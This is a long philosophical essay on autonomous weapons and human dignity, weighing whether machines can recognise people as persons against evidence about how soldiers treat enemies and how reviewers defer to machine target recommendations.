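We can sometimes give proper weight to the fact that someone is a person before we know who they are. Someone who covers an abandoned well to keep children from falling in takes account of children she may never meet. Engineers who program an automated gun to call out a warning can do the same for anyone who approaches the fence it guards.

A rule can express recognition of people as persons even if it covers a whole class of them. A driver who waits for a stranger to cross the road can respect the stranger while responding only to a fact that is true of everyone. If an automated gun holds fire because its designers wanted to protect anyone who might be unarmed, a labourer it spares benefits from their concern, although none of them thought about him in particular.

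A rule for killing people is harder to defend in this way. Covering the well doesn't prevent a child from being heard on anything she might later need to say for herself, but a directive to shoot anyone who aims a rifle condemns a person before anybody knows his circumstances. Heyns made the same complaint about the mandatory death penalty. The soldier at the fence may be aiming only because an officer behind him has threatened to shoot him if he doesn't. The commander who signed the directive may have thought hard about her targets being persons, but she never considered this possibility.

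A control theorist can reply that if the threat is a relevant reason not to shoot, a gun that doesn't respond to it fails the tracking condition. But nobody can list in advance every reason there might be to spare someone. If tracking required a response to all of them, the gun would need something like a person's ability to deal with the unexpected, or the army would have to use it only where no such reasons could arise. The army might manage that on the open sea against unmanned boats, but hardly at a fence that people approach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness, with a threshold that depends on the purpose. Control theorists then have to say how many unforeseen reasons a weapon may miss when the result is someone's death.

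Deciding in advance also has an advantage because, as Devitt points out, people cannot speed up careful thought. A commander thinking calmly in the afternoon may give more weight to a stranger's life than a frightened guard does at dusk, just as someone who expects to drink too much may wisely hand over her car keys beforehand. This is a good argument for rules that stop the guard from shooting, but it does not show that the gun should shoot when the guard would not. The commander could forbid certain shots in advance and still leave the guard free to refuse the rest.

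Devitt defended the idea of acting through machines again under the name Kate Conroy. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) answers the worry that human beings would be missing from the decision. She notes that most modern weapons leave a gap between the decision to use them and their impact. In her view, the law requires commanders to understand what a weapon will do during that gap, so autonomous weapons remain "extensions of human will". She adds that humans in the loop arguably planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. She does not identify particular attacks, but if she is right, people used their control over these systems to cause those harms.

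Conroy's reply explains how a killing can remain a human act. But the commander's act recognised this particular soldier only if thinking about people like him was enough. A general intention can apply to an individual. If a man leaves money to "all my grandchildren", he makes a gift to a grandchild born after he signed the will. But the soldier, unlike that grandchild, may lose his life because he was never considered separately.

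The army could combine the two kinds of recognition. The commander's directive would set the limits, and the gun would have to alert the guard before firing at anyone, so that she could look at the man and refuse. This would meet much of Heyns's concern, but people behind the fence might die before she answered. Anyone who insists on this last look also faces the parity objection, because an officer who shells a trench does not look at each soldier in it.

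## Whether a machine could recognise a person

The army needs a guard to take a last look at the man only if the gun cannot recognise him as a person. If it could, the dignity objection would lose much of its force. Most critics of autonomous weapons deny that a machine could do this, but they disagree about what it lacks, and therefore about whether engineers could ever supply it.

Recognition might require as little as detecting a human shape, or as much as being answerable to the man for what happens to him.

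| Possible requirement | What the gun would have to do |
|---|---|
| Detection | Tell that the shape at the fence is a human being |
| Weighing interests | Count his death as a cost when it selects an action |
| Responding to moral reasons | Hold fire because shooting him would be wrong |
| Caring | Mind whether he lives |
| Consciousness | Have experiences, and so be aware of killing someone |
| Answerability | Accept that he can make claims on it and hold it to account |

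The order is only rough. A dog is conscious and may care about its owner, but we don't expect it to weigh moral reasons.

### Detecting a human being and weighing his interests

Almost everyone in the debate thinks detecting people is necessary but not sufficient. Software already finds people in images well enough for cars to brake for pedestrians, although soldiers, unlike pedestrians, try to hide. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, an essay adapted from testimony to a UN meeting, questions even detection, because computers handle only numbers and a society may reasonably forbid treating people as numbers. In 2006 a German court struck down a law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because the law treated the passengers as statistics. But the law was wrong because it allowed some people to be sacrificed for a larger number of others, a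 decision a general could also make without a computer. It does not follow that a camera wrongs someone by storing his image as numbers.

Engineers can also make a program count a death as a harm, and Zając would ask for little more. It is harder to give that harm the right weight. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that judging whether an attack is proportionate depends too much on context for a machine. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that this is a computational task and that machines are better at such tasks, though he admits he is speculating. His argument is more convincing for estimating how many civilians a strike will kill than for deciding how many deaths the destruction of a bridge is worth. A program can apply an answer to the second question, but people have to supply that answer or choose the examples from which the program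 learns it.

### Can people write moral judgement down as rules?

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines a moral judgement as a judgement about what is right or good, in a sense that we cannot reduce to something else, such as what the law permits. It is not obvious that a gun makes such a judgement when it holds fire because its program lists raised hands as a sign of surrender.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that machines cannot make moral judgements, and that even a machine whose decisions were always correct would not act for the right reasons. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove and that did not apply equally to driverless cars.

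Their argument about judgement goes as follows.

1. A computer follows instructions, so it can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot reduce moral judgement to such a list.
3. A computer therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Most of the argument is about premise 2. The philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle and thoughtful a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in such principles often say that applying them takes good judgement.

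Suppose the gun's rules forbid firing at anyone who stands still with raised hands, and allow firing at anyone who keeps running towards the fence after a warning. A man runs towards the fence because somebody behind him is shooting at him. Engineers can add a rule to protect him, but if McDowell is right, there will always be other cases that need another rule.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because of the restrictions of their coding. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) claims to prove from computability theory that such weapons cannot always act morally, even when a permissible option exists. But such a proof would not show that people do better, because no soldier always acts morally either.

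Systems that learn from examples are a more serious problem for the argument. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post about the argument, pointed out that a machine can infer principles from many examples without anyone having to state them. Language models have since made this reply much stronger. If you describe the running man to a current model, it will probably suggest that he is fleeing, although nobody wrote a rule for his case.

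Purves and his co-authors could answer that a trained model is still a code, because it is a long list of numbers that a computer processes mechanically. But if "code" includes anything a computer can process, McDowell's argument no longer supports premise 2, because that argument was about rules that a person could write down and apply. People cannot state the rules of moral judgement, but it does not follow that no machine can learn to judge.

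The machine may still have learned the wrong thing, like the program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. A model that answers well when someone describes the running man in a sentence may also do much worse when given only a blurred image of him.

### Lawful killing for the wrong reasons

A machine could be useful even if it had no moral judgement. Purves and colleagues distinguished three kinds of mistake. A guard makes an empirical mistake if she takes a pipe for a rifle, and a practical one if she sees that it is a pipe but reacts too late to stop herself shooting. She makes a moral mistake if she knows all the facts and still draws the wrong conclusion about what to do. Purves and colleagues accepted that machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers.

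*Should we stop killer robots?* uses invented figures to compare a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while the machine has no moral judgement but chooses the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Given those error rates, it is hard to insist on sending the soldier.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser replied that a soldier should kill for the right reasons, so accuracy alone is not enough. This idea has a long history in Christian writing on war. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas cared about a soldier's disposition as well as his conduct.

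One of their examples is a racist who fights on the just side of a war and obeys all its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Another, which Dombrovszki quotes in full, is a sociopath whose country is defending itself against an invasion. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he does not regard the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without breaking the laws of war.

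Purves and his co-authors expected readers to be uneasy about sending either the racist or the sociopath to fight. The sociopath is more like the gun at the fence, because both lack a moral reason for what they do, whereas the racist has a bad one. They accepted that some sociopaths will inevitably get into any army, but thought it much worse for a government to deliberately deploy them in large numbers.

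On one common theory, acting for a reason involves a belief and a desire that lead to the action. On another, it involves taking some fact to count in favour of the action. Purves and his co-authors thought that the kind of machine they had in mind could do neither. It may hold fire when a man raises his hands, but not because it wants to spare him or believes he deserves to be spared.

Learning from examples does not answer this argument. Engineers who train a gun on thousands of merciful decisions may get it to make merciful decisions, but this does not show why it makes them. A little boy may also stop hitting his brother only because he fears punishment. We would praise his obedience rather than his moral maturity, and hope that he later comes to care about his brother. Better decisions alone cannot establish that the gun has acquired something like that concern.

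A defender of machines can reply that this standard is too strict. If the gun represents the man as surrendering, holds fire because of this, and would have fired otherwise, perhaps it has a belief and a desire in the only sense we need. The argument then depends on whether beliefs and desires require consciousness, which philosophers dispute.

### Replies to the argument about reasons

A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Purves and Jenkins later accepted this in a paper with the military ethicist Michael Skerker, conceding that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also favours deploying the machines, to save lives. How far the argument about motives succeeds depends on how soldiers think about the people they kill.

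Defense One suggests that it may be a category mistake to demand that a weapon act for the right reasons. Nobody expects a bullet to be considerate, and armies use dogs without expecting them to reflect on morality. This is a good reply if the weapon is only a tool, but it weakens the more the weapon decides for itself.

Dombrovszki thinks commanders need only give their orders with the right intention, because the chain of command makes them responsible for what their soldiers do. He adds that armies want machines without moral feelings because such machines would follow directions precisely. He also doubts that the argument distinguishes weapons from driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to hit. Purves and his co-authors had answered that cars exist for a peaceful purpose and seldom face such choices. If this answer failed, they were willing to let the argument apply to cars too.

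Suppose a landmine could tell soldiers from children and exploded only under soldiers. Oddly, the objection would apply to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. Purves and his co-authors accepted this, but still thought the improved mine would be morally better in that it would spare civilians.

### What it takes to value a life

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that you must know how much your own life matters to you before you can appreciate how much another person's life matters to them. People learn this by choosing projects, working at them, failing, and gradually realising that they will die. A machine may keep a complete log of its actions, but it cannot "fear death nor savor life", so it lacks even the regard for its own life that a sociopath has.

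This resembles Weizenbaum's view that a computer's intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs, but is more specific about which experience the machine lacks. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) calls it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions.

Current systems give no clear sign of caring in this sense. A language model can write movingly about the death of a parent, but it learned to do so from what people wrote about such deaths, so the writing is poor evidence that it cares whether anyone lives. An engineer could program a robot to avoid damage to itself, which would give it something to protect, but not obviously a life that matters to it.

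Skerker and his co-authors use this account to explain how an enemy soldier could be wronged. In their model, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by the other side, but only when the attacker is a person who can bear duties. A client who lets her accountant read her financial records has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. Likewise, they argue, the soldier at the fence has given the guard permission to shoot him, but the guard can't pass that permission on to a gun that can't bear duties.

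Skerker and colleagues say that the guard needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons when she fires. She does not have to be kind or thoughtful, so their argument holds even if most soldiers have bad motives. They can also use this requirement to reply to the parity objection, because an officer who fires a missile has chosen its target himself and can understand the seriousness of what he is doing even at a great distance.

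But soldiers do not literally sign such an agreement, and many of them are conscripts. Skerker and his co-authors set conscripts aside and acknowledge that the account is controversial. They also concede that a simple weapon may be just its user's means of killing. An objection to a sophisticated gun could then fail to apply to a crude one, even if the crude one shot far more people by mistake.

### Non-conscious beings that harm conscious ones

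Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks that critics who complain about mindless machines misdescribe their objection. He imagines a machine whose highest goal is to protect human life. It would risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, and it takes more account of human life than an exhausted soldier might. If critics would still object when this machine killed someone, Haiden argues, they must be objecting to its lack of consciousness.

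Haiden uses "consciousness" to mean having experiences, such as feeling pain or enjoying a piece of music. He bases human dignity on consciousness, drawing on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. When we are rude to a waiter, we treat him as a minor character in our own story, but on reflection we realise that he has a view of his own life, just as we do. Haiden thinks a machine without consciousness could take great interest in preserving the waiter but could never appreciate him as someone with his own point of view.

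Weizenbaum's argument seems to imply that even a conscious alien could not recognise us as persons, so a machine would lack more than consciousness. Consciousness alone would not be enough in any case, since a sadist is conscious but does not recognise the victim as a person. We also do not know how to tell whether a machine is conscious. There is no complete theory of consciousness, as Haiden points out, and a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

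Haiden considers four reasons for thinking that killing by non-conscious machines violates dignity. He finds all of them incomplete and does not claim to have shown that such killing violates dignity.

Heyns feared that people who can kill by pressing a button will come to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden replies that this might happen but need not, and that governments could guard against it by counting the deaths and making those who launch the weapons justify them. Another objection is that nobody can appeal to a machine's humanity. Haiden answers that a machine could be programmed to accept surrender, and might do so more reliably than soldiers who abuse their prisoners. That would not help the terrified boy at the fence, who has not surrendered. A third objection is that autonomous weapons take away their users' chance to act morally, and Haiden answers that people still decide whether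 to launch them.

Haiden takes most seriously the claim that using such a machine expresses disrespect. He compares using one to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. The pianist could fairly feel insulted, even though the critic does her job earnestly. He might also be pleased, because she is widely read and the review will help his career. Haiden concludes that what an act expresses depends partly on how we interpret it, so we first have to settle which acts express proper concern for conscious beings. This is close to Sparrow's reliance on convention.

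### Being answerable to the person affected

In Darwall's later account, respect requires answerability. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and need to improve, so to be useful they would have to respond appropriately when people blame them.

Chatbots already do something like responding to blame. If you tell one that its answer was hurtful, it will usually apologise and try again. But this may be no different from a thermostat responding to a cold room. To be answerable to you, the chatbot would also have to accept that you were entitled to complain, and it is unclear what it could owe you as a result. A robot that learns from blame without being answerable to the people it has wronged would still benefit the next person who approaches the fence.

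### How people rate machines' moral explanations

It is easier to find out whether people think a machine reasons well about morality. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate written explanations of why certain acts were or were not wrong. University students had written some of the explanations, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the others. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. When then asked which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's seemed too good.

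Students are a fairly undemanding comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results are good evidence that a machine can identify the considerations that people think relevant and explain them well. They also make it harder to believe that a computer's moral reasoning will always sound alien. But people who rate an author's virtue from a few paragraphs are judging only the paragraphs, and the racist soldier could write an excellent essay on why we must respect our enemies.

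### Feeling heard by a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied people who received a reply to something they had written about their own lives. The researchers varied both the actual author of the reply, AI or human, and the author named to the recipient. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

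In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants to test how labelling a reply as human or AI changes the way people receive it. AI wrote the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive than participants who were told the truth did. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also rated a reply lower when they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it.

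So people seem to want more from a caring reply than the right words. They may want somebody to have cared about them, and think that a machine cannot. Or they may be prejudiced against machines, and would then miss real concern if a machine had any. We cannot tell from the ratings which is true, because the participants knew no more than the researchers did about whether anything in the machine cared.

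Researchers could test some of the requirements more fully by showing a system many versions of the scene at the fence, changing only whether the man is surrendering, injured or very young, and recording whether its decision changes when it should. This would test whether the system responds to the facts that give us moral reasons, but not whether it cares about the man or is even aware that a man is there.

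## Whether soldiers recognise the people they kill

Researchers could show the same scenes to a human guard. Critics of autonomous weapons usually assume that she would respond to the man as a person and that the gun could not. If soldiers seldom respond this way, replacing the guard with a gun takes less from the man than the critics suppose. The best evidence that soldiers sometimes respond to the people they target as persons comes from their own memoirs.

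### Orwell and the man holding up his trousers

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell and another man crept to within about a hundred yards of a Fascist trench near Huesca, hoping to shoot someone through a gap in the parapet. They stayed too long and were still in a ditch when it got light, with two hundred yards of flat ground behind them. When Republican aircraft flew over, a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands.

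Orwell (1943), in *Looking back on the Spanish war*, recalls that he did not shoot a man who was holding up his trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but the man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself", and Orwell did not feel like shooting him.

Orwell had learned nothing about the man's character or politics. He already knew that there were human beings in the trench, but this affected his decision whether to shoot only when he saw the man holding up his trousers. An engineer writing rules for an automated gun would probably not think to include such a detail.

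Orwell thought the incident showed very little, because such things happen all the time in all wars, though he gave no evidence that they do. He held fire only "partly" because of the trousers. He was also a poor shot, and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench while the enemy watched the aircraft.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, discusses Orwell's story with four others like it, under the heading "Naked Soldiers". His quotation omits Orwell's remark about getting back to the trench, which makes the story look more purely moral than it was. The poet Wilfred Owen described a lone German running towards Owen's company in 1917 with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if about to dive into the earth. The German looked so funny that nobody offered to shoot him, and the company soon took him prisoner. At Anzio in the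 Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering across the line of fire at sunrise, apparently enjoying the spring, and told his men only to scare him away.

Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, wrote that he had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu immediately wanted one too. He believed in the war and knew it was his duty to fire, but he felt that killing one man like that would be murder. He didn't shoot, and when he asked his corporal whether he would, the corporal refused too.

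Through a telescopic sight, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed him. Graves evidently saw the man as more than a target, but his reluctance did not prevent the killing.

We cannot tell from five accounts by unusually thoughtful writers how often soldiers behave like this, and a soldier who shot a bathing man without a second thought had less reason to write about it. Soldiers who fire may also have recognised their targets as people. On Sparrow's view, a guard can recognise an enemy as a person by asking whether she may shoot him, even if she then shoots him.

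### Whether sparing such a man is a duty

Walzer thinks that killing these men would have been permissible. He says the refusals seem central to the rules of war, because recognising someone's right to life means recognising a fellow creature who is not threatening you. But a soldier doesn't regain that right while he is bathing. Soldiers as a class train to fight, carry weapons and fight on command. Even a conscript, in Walzer's view, "has allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man", so his enemies can expose him to the highest risks without violating his rights.

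Walzer therefore regards the refusals as acts of kindness, in which soldiers did less than the rules permitted. Such kindness can endanger others. Trevelyan's sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

Armies have sometimes tried to turn this kindness into a rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them in. Walzer says people have fought some wars in which soldiers could attack only those who were actually fighting. But he thinks such arrangements never last, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, and the weaker side refuses to accept them.

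Revisionists about the ethics of war dispute his starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that the law of armed conflict is morally justified in itself. In their view, the bathing soldier might have a right not to be killed, for instance if his side is fighting a just war, even though the law lets his enemies shoot him.

### Marshall's claim that most soldiers did not fire

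If most soldiers were reluctant to kill, Orwell's reaction would seem less unusual. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action in the Second World War. He thought their civilian upbringing had made them strongly inhibited about killing. Walzer repeats the claim without questioning it. But he doubts that this inhibition explains his five cases, because all five writers were willing to fire in general.

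Historians have since cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures, which he said came from group interviews with soldiers soon after combat. In 1988 Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably never collected such statistics. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of them, and an officer who had accompanied him to interviews did not recall him asking who had fired.

Some soldiers certainly did not fire, but they may have been frightened, unable to see an enemy, or anxious not to give away their position. Walzer notes that the soldiers Marshall interviewed could rarely give reasons for not firing. A soldier who freezes spares his enemy, but not because the enemy is a person. So even if Marshall's figures were right, they would be poor evidence that soldiers recognised their enemies as persons.

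### The survey of American troops in Iraq

In 2006 a US Army team studying the mental health of troops in Iraq became the first such team to ask them about battlefield ethics. The survey, usually called MHAT IV after the team, included 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*).

Troops were asked whether they agreed that "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect" (Los Angeles Times, *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*). Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines did, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. In both groups, 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, according to Human Rights First. The Los Angeles Times also reports that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow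 torture to save a comrade's life.

Harben reports that about 10 per cent of troops also admitted to damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, when they did not need to. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

At a press conference, the army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, asked people to remember that these troops had seen friends killed and injured. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* also reports her as saying that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. Her claim may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who reported mistreating non-combatants.

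The survey probably exaggerates how common these attitudes were in the whole force, because officials told reporters that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, according to HuffPost. Some of the soldiers who did not agree with the statement about dignity may have been neutral, and others may not have agreed because the word "all" included civilians who helped to plant bombs. The statement was also about treatment in general, so the answers can't show what anyone thought about before firing.

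Soldiers have less reason to be hostile to non-combatants than to enemy fighters. If many soldiers would not endorse respect even for non-combatants, we cannot assume that a soldier aiming at an enemy gives much weight to the fact that the enemy is a person.

### Distance and dehumanisation

Many people believe that killing is easier for a gunner who fires at coordinates and sees nobody than for a soldier like Orwell, who could see the man's trousers. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that soldiers resist killing most strongly at close quarters and hardly at all at long range, though he relied heavily on Marshall's figures.

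Better evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake. When the man was in another room and participants could hear only his pounding on the wall, 65 per cent continued to the highest level. The figure fell to 40 per cent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 per cent when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

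Participants in every version believed they were hurting a human being, but this influenced them less when the man was out of sight. Almost a third continued even while holding his hand down, which suggests that being close to someone does not guarantee much recognition either. We can't apply the percentages to soldiers, because nobody was threatening the participants and the man was not an enemy.

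The way people describe their victims can also affect how they treat them. In 1975 the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues asked students to set the strength of shocks for a group whose work they were supervising. Students who had overheard someone call the group animalistic gave stronger shocks than those who had heard it praised. The word "Fascist" may have had a similar effect on Orwell until he saw the man holding up his trousers. Walzer thinks that soldiers' stereotypes of their enemies contain some truth, because a man who is trying to kill you has cut himself off from you. But he adds that seeing an enemy do something ordinary, such as smoking, can break down the stereotype.

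People can be cruel to those they recognise as human. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported experiments in 2017 in which dehumanising people made participants more willing to harm them for personal gain, but no more willing to harm people they thought deserved it. Someone who wants revenge may need the victim to be a person who can understand why he is suffering. Teaching soldiers that the enemy are human might therefore do little to restrain one whose friend has just died.

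### Drone crews who watch a target for days

Until recently, soldiers usually couldn't see a distant enemy well. The crew of an armed drone can now watch one man for days from thousands of kilometres away, seeing him eat, greet his neighbours and play with his children.

In 2012 Colonel D. Scott Brenton, who flew drones over Afghanistan from a base in New York State, told the *New York Times* that he saw children playing football and parents with their children. He said he fired only when the women and children were not around. He also said that he felt no emotional attachment to the enemy and was doing his duty. His remarks suggest that he took careful account of bystanders. They do not show whether he gave any weight to the humanity of the people he killed, since he could have done so without feeling attached to them.

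Surveillance can lead a crew to recognise a man as a person, or simply help them target him. If they learn when he walks his daughter to school, they may find it emotionally harder to kill him, or they may just use his routine to work out when he will be alone on the road.

The distress of drone crews is weak evidence that they recognise their targets as persons, though people often cite it. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found similar rates of mental-health diagnoses in the two groups. Distance therefore did not seem to protect the drone pilots, but long hours and shift work could also have made them ill, and pilots may hide problems that could stop them flying. Grief after a strike is also weak evidence that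 the pilot gave the target's life proper weight beforehand, when doing so could still have affected the decision to kill.

### Whether rare mercy is enough

A critic who accepts all this can still reply that the number of people spared is irrelevant to Heyns's complaint, which was that an autonomous weapon removes any possibility of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Suppose a country's president can pardon prisoners but almost never does. No prisoner has a right to a pardon, yet a prisoner could reasonably object if the government abolished the power and nobody could consider his petition. Likewise, the bathing soldier may have no right to mercy, as Walzer holds, but still have a right to an enemy who could show it.

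This reply depends on the possibility being real, and a guard who sees only a red square cannot notice anyone's trousers. It would also have to explain why the chance of mercy is worth the chance of cruelty that comes with it. A guard who is free to spare a man the rules allow her to shoot may also be able to shoot a man they protect. An army could reduce that risk by letting her veto the gun's shots but not order her own. Her prejudices could still determine whom she spared, but they could not add to the number killed.

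### Whether cruelty supports machines or better training

Arkin used survey evidence of this kind to argue that machines might behave better than soldiers. The same evidence can also support efforts to improve soldiers' behaviour, which the army tried in Iraq the following year.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes a programme for a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed their own subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed with them what soldiers should do in similar situations. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers before the training with answers from 421 soldiers about three months after it.

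| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are large changes for such a short course, although the fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had just heard what their commanders expected may have been less willing to admit misconduct. But the second group had seen more of some kinds of combat, and in the wider force soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, so we might have expected the figures to rise without the training.

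Warner and colleagues also found that the amount of combat a soldier had experienced was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they accounted for combat. If danger and loss make soldiers cruel, an army might get better behaviour by letting the guard decide from a safe bunker. But Milgram's results suggest that she might care less about people she saw only on a screen.

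To test whether training reduces unlawful shootings, an army could train randomly chosen units first and the others later, and judge the results from video and civilian complaints instead of soldiers' own reports. It could then compare trained soldiers at the fence, trained soldiers in the bunker and an autonomous gun in similar encounters. If training brought the soldiers' rate of unlawful shootings down to the gun's, their cruelty would no longer be a reason to replace them. If soldiers in both places still committed many more abuses than the gun, Arkin's case would be much stronger.

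Such a trial could show how often soldiers hold their fire out of mercy, but not whether people are owed the possibility of mercy. The army would have to record each time a soldier could lawfully have fired but chose not to, and ask him why. Some would describe something like Orwell's sight of an enemy soldier holding up his trousers as he ran, and others would say that they were a poor shot or wanted to get back to their trench.

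## What experiments show about people who review machine recommendations

Armies increasingly ask soldiers to approve or refuse targets that software proposes, instead of finding targets themselves. The soldiers are there to correct the software's judgement with their own, but a soldier who approves almost every target adds only a formal approval. Catching the machine's mistakes is one of the three jobs that people expect a human in the loop to do, and experiments can show how often reviewers do it.

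### Why reviewers go along with machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. The guard makes an error of commission if the system at the fence misidentifies a pipe as a rifle and she approves the shot without looking. She makes an error of omission if an attacker approaches and she never looks up because the system gives no alert.

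Psychologists first studied how people review machine recommendations mainly in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to announce, and did worse than students who had no aid. Some followed the aid's wrong instructions even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

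Lack of time is one cause. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations needs more than 83 hours. At 30 seconds each, she needs just over eight hours, but she may not have time to read much more than the machine's conclusion.

The machine may also have filtered what the guard sees. Douer and Meyer ask how responsible a person can be when all her information comes through the system. If the system shows the guard only the frames in which the pipe looks most like a rifle, she could study them for an hour and still repeat its mistake.

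Disagreeing with the machine can also put a reviewer's career at risk. A guard who approves a bad shot can point to the recommendation, but if she refuses and lets an attacker through, she has overruled the machine on her own authority. This is plausible, but experiments hardly test it because participants' careers don't depend on their answers.

Reviewers may also lose skills through lack of practice, but a 20-minute experiment cannot detect a decline that happens over years. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) discusses this danger as "moral deskilling".

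A more accurate machine can make checking worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. (This is Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, not the philosopher Leonard Kahn.)

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the Vincennes did this when they rejected the combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian.

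### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a decision to kill. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

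The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, and the robot told them it was fallible. After participants gave an answer, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

| Result | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
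| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

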